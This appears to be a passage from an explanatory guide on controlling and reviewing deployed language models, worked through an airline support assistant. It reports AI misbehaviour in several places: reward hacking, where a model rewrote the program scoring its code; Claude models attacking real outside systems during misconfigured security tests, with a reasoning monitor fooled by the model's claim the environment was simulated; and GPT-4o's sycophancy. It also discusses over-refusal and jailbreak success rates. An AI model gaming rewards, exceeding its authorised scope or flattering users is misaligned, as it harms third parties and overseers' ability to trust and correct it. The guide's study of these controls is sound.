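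Stricter error limits remove more of the text. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims, and Chen and colleagues found that high targets produced many empty or uninformative answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off in systems that search several times before answering. For the 0.2% limit on refund errors, the airline would need at least 499 marked answers. With exactly 499, the threshold would be the highest score among them, so a single confidently stated falsehood could raise it enough to remove almost everything.

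The guarantee can also fail when the new cases differ from the marked ones. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, correctness could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the marked examples brought correctness back to the target but produced many more empty answers. The airline would therefore have to mark new examples whenever its model or the mix of questions changed.

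Filtering is also risky for refund advice because a true claim can mislead when the filter removes its condition. If the filter keeps "We offer bereavement fares" and removes "You must apply before you travel", the customer may make the same mistake as Moffatt. For refunds, the airline would do better to refer the whole conversation when any claim falls below the threshold. It could use the filter for replies in which no fact depends on another, such as a list of an airport's facilities.

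## Limiting what the system can say and do

Better sources and well-placed abstention make false replies rarer, but they don't stop the assistant from promising a refund that the airline forbids or paying the same refund twice. To prevent these errors, the airline needs controls on what the model can write and which actions the software will carry out. How much a control can guarantee depends largely on where in the system it acts.

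### Four levels at which a control can act

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a running generative model as four nested loops. At the token level, the model computes how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. At the layer level, it passes the result through processing steps called layers, each of which updates the model's activations, the internal values it holds for every token. At the generation level, it turns the last layer's output into one more token and starts again. At the interaction level, it completes a reply or an action, and a customer or a tool responds. Each step at one level needs a full run of the levels inside it, so a 200-token reply from a 40-layer model takes 8,000 layer steps.

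Operators control almost nothing at the token level, where the developer's choice of architecture decides most things before training. Activation steering acts on the model's layers, and constrained decoding acts on the generation of each token. System prompts, filters and permissions act at the interaction level. Preference training changes the model's weights (its learned parameters) before the model runs. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat it as the slowest loop in the system.

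### Preference training

To train a model on preferences, developers ask people which of two outputs they prefer, fit a reward model that predicts those choices, and then adjust the main model so that its outputs earn more reward. A penalty keeps it close to a reference version, typically the same model before this stage. The quantity that training tries to raise, averaged over the model's own outputs *x*, is

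R(x) − β · ln[π(x) / π_ref(x)]

where *R* is the reward, π(x) and π_ref(x) are the probabilities that the new model and the reference give to the output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that maximise this average are proportional to

π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

In the bereavement example, the model wrote "before" with a probability of 0.98 and "after" with a probability of 0.02. If the true version, "before", earns five more points of reward and β is 1, the odds of the false version fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The false version then appears about once in 7,300 replies instead of once in 50, though no finite reward can reduce its probability to zero.

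The reward model is also only a stand-in for what people want. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that it can go out of date as preferences change, and that the model being trained can exploit it. In a coding experiment they cite, the model could rewrite the program that scored its work. Its early attempts to cheat failed and it went back to solving the tasks, but it returned to cheating once that raised its reward more than further improvement did. The penalty limits how far a model drifts from the reference but doesn't repair a faulty reward. Small later changes to the weights can also weaken the effects of preference training, so an airline that trains a model further on its own chat logs should repeat its safety tests.

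### System prompts and trained priority

A system prompt is the cheapest control, and it works only as well as the model's training to follow it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking that OpenAI trains into its models as an exact rule. The ranking has four roles: system, developer, user and tool. Under this scheme the airline's standing instructions would go in the developer message, below OpenAI's own system message. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that role *i* allows. Working down the ranking,

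Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

An airline might allow its assistant to give only replies that follow its refund policy. If a customer asks for a reply in French, the assistant can satisfy both, so it should answer in French and follow the policy. If the customer demands a refund that the policy forbids, the assistant can't satisfy both, so it should follow the policy and refuse the refund.

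A trained model only approximates this rule. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicting instructions that a second model wrote to exploit its current weaknesses, and a short program graded each response. They kept the underlying tasks easy, such as including a given word, so that failures would reflect the conflict rather than the task's difficulty. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attempts to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attempt in eight still succeeded. Results for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

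Operators can try to strengthen the ranking by spelling it out in the prompt, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which it barely helped. McCauley and colleagues found that a detailed warning about instructions inside tool results raised average compliance from 63% to 76%, but the effect varied widely between models. Compliance rose from 31% to 89% for Grok 4.20 and stayed at about 5% for Qwen3 235B. Zhang and colleagues note that training covers fewer than five levels of authority, so an operator who defines more is relying on the model to generalise.

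Instructions can also make the rest of an answer worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that simple instructions to avoid certain words degraded answers even more than instructions to use a particular format.

### Constrained decoding on a refund decision

With constrained decoding, the software enforces a format instead of asking for it. The operator supplies a grammar, which is a formal description of every permitted output. Before each token, the software sets the probability of every token that the grammar forbids to zero and rescales the rest:

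p_masked(token) = p(token) / Z for a permitted token, and 0 for any other

where *Z* is the total probability of the permitted tokens.

Suppose the airline's refund system accepts one of three words: approve, deny or escalate. A customer's claim is unclear, so the right decision is to escalate it to staff. With invented probabilities, and each word counted as one token, *Z* is 0.60:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
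|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| deny | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| escalate | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| anything else | 0.40 | 0 |

The refund system can now read every decision, but 92% of the decisions on this claim would be wrong. If the software always picks the most probable token, all of the decisions would be wrong.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking can't lower the chance of a right answer if the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. The proof relies on dividing by *Z*, which is never more than 1. In the table, this division raises the chance of the right answer from 5% to 8%, but it also raises the chance of a wrong approval from 30% to 50%. Nguyen and colleagues count an unreadable output as a wrong answer, which is reasonable in a benchmark. For the airline, though, an unreadable output stops the process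 until someone looks at it, while a wrong approval pays out money. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) likewise treats a wrong answer in a valid format as more worrying than a broken format.

The proof also fails if the grammar leaves out the right answer, as it would if the airline offered only "approve" and "deny". Including the third option may not be enough for a small model. In *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), Janghoon Lee gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters 200 requests in English and Korean. Each request came once with a suitable tool among ten and once with ten unsuitable tools, where the right answer was "None". Limiting the output to the ten tool names and "None", rather than letting the models answer freely, clearly reduced correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and did not increase them in any. When there was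 a suitable tool, the models chose it more often with the limit in all six combinations.

Some of that loss came from limiting the answer to one line. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit lowered the score by 20.0 points, and the mask restored 19.5 of them. The airline should therefore compare how often its assistant escalates with and without the mask, and let it reason before it has to choose.

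Other experiments also separate form from content. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without masking, between 79% and 100% of each model's outputs were in the required format. With masking, all five models reached 100%. Masking also fixed some content, such as prices written as text instead of numbers. But when a task called for a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B always made only the search, because the format allowed it to omit the email. Llama-1B made both calls and got full marks, although its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that masking did not improve accuracy for models that already wrote valid tool calls.

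Most of the harm that people attribute to masking seems to come from asking the model for a particular format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that the request lowered the accuracy of six open-weight models by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost little or no accuracy from the request. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss.

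How much enforcing a format slows a model depends on the software used. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a format and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines took an average of 2 to 5 seconds and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%.

Anthropic's documentation states that outputs will have valid formats, types and required fields, but another page lists two exceptions: the output may not match the required format if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its length limit. The airline's refund system should therefore treat any output it can't read as "escalate".

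### Activation steering

Activation steering adds a vector, which is a list of numbers, to the model's activations as it runs. In the simplest version the vector is fixed, so it pushes every reply equally hard, including replies that needed no push. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a version that measures first. A sensor, which developers fit beforehand to labelled examples, turns the activations *h* into a reading of some feature such as negative tone:

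reading = w · h + b

If the reading is above the permitted maximum, the software adds the smallest vector that brings it back:

u = (maximum − reading) · w / ‖w‖²

A matching formula applies below the minimum, and between the limits the software adds nothing.

For example, in a model with two activations instead of thousands, if *h* = (2, 1), *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = 0, the reading is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If the maximum is 5, then *u* = −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The activations become (1.4, 0.2) and the reading becomes 5.

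In the results that Amo Alonso and Pavone reproduce, this method made Llama-3-8B's text less negative without making it less natural, and slowed a simulated robot without lowering its success rate. Tone and speed are broad features, and steering did poorly on specific details in the SteerEval tests. An airline that ran its own model might therefore use this method to control tone, but not to control what the model says about the deadline for a bereavement claim.

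### Whether feedback can do what training cannot

Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that training alone can't certify behaviour that depends on context, because no developer can list every user, task and situation in advance. They say reliable behaviour needs a feedback mechanism that measures what the model is doing as it runs and corrects it.

They are right about certification, since the arithmetic of preference training suggests that it makes bad outputs rarer without ruling them out. But training can still help in contexts that developers didn't list. GPT-5 Mini, for example, became more robust on kinds of conflict that its training tasks did not include. Feedback also has trouble with unlisted contexts, because developers fit the sensor in advance and it can misread situations that its labelled examples didn't cover. Constrained decoding avoids this by checking tokens against an exact rule,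 but a grammar that can restrict the output to one of three words can't specify which decision is right.

A practical advantage of feedback is that an operator can change a limit in an afternoon, or set different limits for different customers, without retraining the model.

The guarantees that exist so far are narrow. GenCtrl's sampling method certifies, at a stated confidence, which outputs an operator can reach. The steering formula guarantees the sensor's reading at one layer, but later layers can still change the result, and the text can be bad even when the reading is good. The third guarantee is that strong enough skip connections, which carry activations past each layer unchanged, keep the activations of different tokens from merging faster than a chosen rate. This helps the model to work at all, but doesn't limit what it writes.

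Amo Alonso and Pavone propose a single controller that coordinates all four levels, because researchers have so far tested each controller alone and a correction at one level changes the conditions at the others. They also propose architectures designed for control from the start, and whole-system certificates that a regulator could require before release.

### Filters on messages and replies

A filter is a classifier that reads the customer's message before the model does, or the model's reply before the customer does, and blocks what it classes as a violation. It works with a rented model because it needs only the text. Like a grader, though, it raises mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a filter catches 99% of violations (its sensitivity), wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, and checks a million replies of which 0.1% are violations:

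| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable replies | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

990 / (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

If staff handled every blocked reply at C$8 each, the airline would spend about C$88,000 a month, C$80,000 of it on false alarms. With perfect sensitivity, the share of alarms that are real would still be about 9% (1,000 of 10,990). Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%.

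A slower, more thorough second filter could recheck only the 10,980 blocked replies. If it kept 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 940 real and 500 false alarms would remain, so 65% would be real. However, about 60 violations would get through instead of 10. These figures assume that the two filters' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if both run on similar models.

Filters can screen actions as well as text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier allows or blocks each action. According to early Anthropic figures reported by Resilient Cyber, the classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic and missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. If one action in a thousand went beyond what the user wanted, about one in six alarms would be real.

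A miss rate also depends on which cases the tester chooses. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. This was partly because the classifier did not check some file edits. Ordinary work contains fewer ambiguous requests, so 81% does not estimate the miss rate in daily use, but the test shows that the 17% miss rate does not apply where permission is unclear.

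### Over-refusal

Any control that blocks or discourages outputs can also block ones the operator wants. Declining allowed requests is called over-refusal. For example, an airline's customers mention death, medication and sporting rifles for ordinary reasons, and a self-harm filter could easily stop a conversation about a bereavement fare.

Guo and colleagues wanted to keep GPT-5 Mini from learning shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password appears. They added training tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. In one, the instructions give a password and state that it is not confidential. GPT-5 Mini's score on such tasks rose from 0.79 to 1.00. On a similar test from another source, its score went from 0.91 to 0.90, so the improvement may not extend far beyond the kind of task used in training.

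Compliance scores can hide unnecessary refusals. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, a refusal could count as obeying a prohibition, so they tested 365 harmless requests separately. On average, models handled 97% to 98% of these correctly. At the airline's volume, a 2% error rate would affect 20,000 conversations a month.

Over-refusal can also lead operators to switch to a weaker model. Anthropic's documentation for its 2025 models suggests that developers who often run into refusals with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try the older Sonnet 4, which has different usage restrictions. The airline should keep a set of harmless messages that look risky, test the system on them after every change to a prompt, filter or model, and count each refusal towards its limit on needless handovers.

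### Permissions and confirmation

Permissions are limits that ordinary software enforces on an agent's actions. Before the airline's refund tool pays anything, its code could check that the booking belongs to the logged-in customer, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the amount is no more than the fare. If a check fails, the tool pays nothing, whatever the model wrote. An instruction to the model is much weaker. McCauley and colleagues found that models obeyed written restrictions on the details of a tool call, such as its target, 91.5% of the time on average.

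Permissions don't prevent a system from taking a permitted action when it shouldn't. A mistaken approval would pass all three checks if the customer was right and the amount was allowable. Permissions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools from anything they could damage, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

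When a fixed rule is too blunt, the software can ask a person to confirm an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of such requests. Most are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, but requiring approval doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the request. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, after finding that it matched or beat manual review on every measure tested. When it first released the feature, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments because its classifier might still allow some risky actions. The airline could require confirmation only for large or unusual refunds, so that staff would see few enough requests to read each one.

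### When a description stands in for a limit

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident. In each test, the model was given a fictional hacking exercise and a prompt stating that it had no internet access, but the people running the tests had misconfigured them and left the internet reachable.

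The models acted on real systems in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real, but continued in most of the reruns.

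Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it also blamed the models for recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning they read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

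These incidents show that stating a limit does not enforce it. The sentence about internet access was false because the software did not impose the limit it described. Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments as intended would have prevented all four incidents. The incidents do not clearly show whether models obey prohibitions, because none of the prompts stated which systems were off limits. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

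Isolation isn't always possible, because many useful agents need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic argues that a model should behave well when other safeguards fail. The misconfiguration supports this view, since it shows that people can make mistakes when they set up enforced limits.

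Filters might have helped, but the models ran without the usual ones, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic later found that the cybersecurity classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and that auto mode would have blocked two of them. A monitor that relied on the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. A filter on actions should therefore assess what an action does, using evidence that doesn't come from the model.

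For the airline, the equivalent mistake would be a system prompt that tells the assistant it can't see other passengers' bookings while its database account can open all of them. Engineers can check for this without involving the model by logging in with the assistant's account and trying to open someone else's booking. They can repeat the test after every configuration change.

### What each control guarantees, costs and leaves open

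| Control | Where it acts | Guarantees | Costs | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Weights, before use | Nothing about any single output | Computing power; possible over-refusal | Faulty or outdated rewards; rare bad outputs |
| System prompt and trained priority | Interaction | Nothing; compliance varies by model and wording | Little to write; can lower answer quality | Conflicts where the model follows the wrong source |
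| Constrained decoding | Generation | The form of a completed output, unless the model refuses | Some speed; some accuracy in open models | Whether the content is right |
| Activation steering | Layers | At most, a sensor's reading at one layer | Access to internals; fitting the sensor | Specific details; what the final text says |
| Filters | Interaction | Nothing beyond error rates measured on similar traffic | False alarms, which outnumber real ones when violations are rare | Missed violations; unfamiliar cases |
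| Permissions | Interaction | The software blocks forbidden actions, if configured correctly | Setup and upkeep; lost flexibility | Bad decisions within the limits; configuration errors |
| Confirmation | Interaction | A person approved the action | Staff time and delay | Whether the person checked it |

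## What human review catches and misses

An airline that asks staff to confirm large refunds relies on them to notice the wrong ones. Most deployments similarly rely on a person to catch mistakes, whether that is an employee, a lawyer signing a brief or the customer. That person needs time to read the case, the competence to recognise a mistake, access to the sources and the authority to overrule the system. A reviewer who sees only the assistant's draft can correct its spelling but can't tell whether a 90-day deadline it mentions exists. Reviewers will also soon stop holding replies back for checking if their manager complains about every delay.

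People with all of these advantages still miss errors because of automation bias, or over-reliance on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the system did not flag. A reviewer who approves a forbidden refund because the assistant recommended it would be making an error of commission, while one who overlooks a missing deadline because the assistant did not flag it would be making an error of omission.

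### How often people accept wrong answers

The closest parallel to the airline's case is a test of doctors. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, according to Epocrates, and Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

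If 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, review caught only 25% to 35% of the errors. The airline set its tolerances assuming that staff would catch 80% of wrong drafts, which allowed the assistant 50 per 100,000 conversations. If staff caught only 30%, the limit would fall to about 14. The simulation was small, and physicians may take more care with real patients, but the airline would be unwise to rely on the 80% figure without measuring how many wrong drafts its staff catch.

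In a larger experiment, reported in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of the participants could choose to ask a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. People who asked the chatbot followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

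The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it includes people who never opened the chat.

In a second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not clearly change how often they followed wrong advice (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without the limit). In a third, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. People then rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, up from 20.0%, but still followed more than half of it.

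### Warnings, citations and expertise

A general warning that an AI might be wrong is not enough to stop people from accepting its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told students that their AI advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically, then had them discuss science and logic questions with it. When students weren't told the correct answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Every participant saw the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped a little. The researchers had also instructed the model to persuade, which an airline would not do.

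Displaying the model's confidence can help only if that confidence is reliably lower for wrong answers. It was not for most models in the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues. Access to a chatbot can also inflate people's own confidence. Participants in Shaw and Nave's study rated their confidence at 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

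Sources seem more useful to reviewers than explanations. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. The airline should therefore show reviewers the policy passage instead of the assistant's explanation, and put it next to the draft so that checking takes less effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort.

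Experts are usually less likely than novices to follow wrong AI advice, but they still sometimes do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that an estimated 8.3% of West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in an easy identification task, compared with 18.2% of the general public.

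Some evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the result. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) showed automation bias in only about 7% of cases.

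Biro's physicians were also experts doing a familiar task, yet they missed most of the errors. One possible reason for the difference is that the pathologists formed an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion and were reluctant to abandon it, while the physicians started from a finished draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide first. For large refunds, the airline could have staff read the policy and decide before they see the assistant's decision. This takes longer, and staff might also resist correct decisions, as the pathologists did.

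### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

A system that is usually right gives people good reason to trust it, even when it is wrong. In the first experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, each student had four conversations with the model and learned the correct answer after each. In a fifth, the model argued against the student's answer to a question the student felt unsure about. When the model had been right in all four earlier conversations, 96% of students accepted a false answer from it, compared with 71% when it had been right in two and wrong in two.

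These percentages come from groups of only 24 and 21 students. Across true and false final answers combined, the difference in acceptance between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.086), although the students' confidence shifted significantly more towards the model with the perfect record.

Reviewers at the airline would see much longer runs of correct answers. If 90 of 50,000 refund conversations are wrong, someone who spends two minutes on each will come across an error about once every 18.5 hours of reading. A better model would make that interval longer, and reviewers might become less attentive. If errors fell from 100 to 50 a month while the share that reviewers missed rose from 40% to 80%, customers would still receive 40 wrong replies a month.

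The airline can measure this by planting known errors among the drafts, much as airport security software adds images of weapons to luggage X-rays. If staff catch 160 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. Telling reviewers immediately which errors they missed also gives them the feedback that helped people in both sets of experiments. The software must block any planted reply that a reviewer approves, or a customer will receive it.

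### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers can fail to catch invented citations even though they have the training, databases and professional duty to check what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers for a plaintiff suing an airline submitted a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the decisions, but these also came from ChatGPT and so were not an independent check. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records the details.

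*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, had identified 2,334 such cases by 23 November 2026. His database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many entries involve people representing themselves, not failures of professional review. In the October data, Vaquill AI, a legal software company, counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

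The count in Charlotin's database can't show how often human review fails, because Charlotin does not track how many filings used AI or how many fake citations exist. An invented case that both the opposing lawyer and the judge missed would not appear in the database.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. He may be right, but the fourth quarter was not over, and he adds older cases as he finds them. Errors may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A quick search will show that a case doesn't exist, but finding a misquotation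 requires reading the real case.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist sent an email passing on an academic's concerns about the report's references. The email, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, listed two books that their supposed author said did not exist and an article nobody could find. It also listed a real article that Deloitte had cited under the wrong title to support a point about software design.

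In a letter to the Department of Finance dated 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said that staff had used generative AI to format citations and shorten a summary of a court case. It said that the team had been trained to check outputs against sources, and that a review had corrected some errors but not all. On 14 October, Deloitte apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It is unclear from the letters whether reviewers checked the references to invented works and failed to catch them, or never checked those references.

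By 26 September, before the apology, Deloitte had completed a second review under its chief risk officer. It had corrected the references and the court summary, and maintained that its findings and recommendations still stood. The department had asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reports that it did. Formatting citations probably seemed too minor a task to need close checking. An operator that reviews only the tasks it considers risky can miss such errors.

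### What the airline can afford to review

Reading a million conversations a month at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours. The airline would need about 220 reviewers, each reading for 150 hours a month. At C$30 an hour, they would cost C$1 million a month, while the 90 pieces of wrong refund advice would cost about C$73,000 if each cost as much as Moffatt's.

Review may also take longer than two minutes. In a simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that rate, the airline's total would be 75,000 hours. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves.

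Reviewing only the 50,000 refund conversations would take about 1,700 hours and cost C$50,000. If staff caught 80% of the errors before the replies went out, they would prevent about C$58,000 of losses, slightly more than the review cost. If they caught 30%, they would prevent only C$22,000.

Suppose the airline can afford to review 10,000 conversations a month, or 333 hours of reading. In this invented example, two thirds of the wrong refund advice falls in the fifth of refund conversations with the lowest confidence scores, and the fifth with the largest sums accounts for 60% of the money at stake:

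| Conversations reviewed | Wrong refund advice among them | Share of losses | What the review misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from all conversations | 0.9 | 1% | Almost every individual error |
| Random, from refund conversations | 18 | 20% | Four fifths of refund errors; errors on other topics |
| Lowest confidence, refunds | 60 | 67% | Errors the assistant makes confidently |
| Largest sums, refunds | 18 | 60% | Most errors about smaller sums |

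Reviewing the assistant's low-confidence answers finds the most errors, but it would miss a wrong deadline that the assistant confidently repeats every time from an outdated policy. Reviewing answers that involve large sums would catch some of these confident errors, but could miss a fault that costs thousands of customers C$20 each.

A random sample of all conversations prevents almost nothing, but it is the only one of the four that can measure the overall failure rate or reveal unexpected problems on any topic. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand would appear in the sample about ten times. The low-confidence cases can't be used to estimate an overall rate because their error rate is 0.6%, more than three times the 0.18% for all refund conversations.

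The airline would do best to spend most of its review hours on low-confidence and high-value refunds and keep some for random checks. If staff read a random 1,500 of the 40,000 higher-confidence refund conversations a month and find no errors, there could still be up to 80 errors in the 40,000 by the rule of three, even if the reviewers miss nothing.

### Where checking is cheap

Human review works much better when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A programmer who asks a model for a function that sorts bookings by date can run it on a hundred bookings in seconds. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the model's explanation was, and testing stays just as rigorous after a thousand functions. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with solving the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and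 resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

Human review also works well for transcripts, because a reviewer can compare them with what the speaker said. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions remained harder to spot, since the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

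Tests can also miss problems that nobody thought to check for. A refund function can pass every test and still refund twice when two passengers share a booking, if no test covers shared bookings. If the model wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Passing tests is also weak evidence that the code is secure or does what the customer needed.

Reviewers also miss errors when they skip quick checks. Looking up a book title or a court case takes a minute or two, yet Deloitte's staff and the lawyers in *Mata* let invented ones through. Software can make such checks routine. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this, and the airline's software could compare every deadline in a draft with the current policy before a person sees it. Reviewers could then spend their two minutes on questions that software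 can't settle, such as whether an unusual family relationship qualifies for a bereavement fare.

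## Monitoring a system in service and deciding when to withdraw it

An assistant that passed every test before release can still get worse in service, because its failure rate changes with the mix of requests, the documents, the system prompt and the model version. The airline may change a policy while the search index still holds the old page, or a partner airline may change the data its booking system returns. The computers and software that run the model can also develop faults, even when the model hasn't changed.

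Running a fixed set of test questions every day helps separate these causes. If accuracy on the fixed questions falls, the model, its instructions, its documents or its servers have probably changed. If accuracy holds steady while failures among real customers rise, customers are probably asking different things, or a policy has changed and the test's answer key is out of date. Pan and colleagues list both errors on such known cases and statistical changes in the requests as signs of drift.

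### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several adjustments, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the adjustments weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

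The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a developer gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The people in the test seemed to like the update. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

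The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on users' ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for good ratings. A model that had learned to please users would likely do well on the test.

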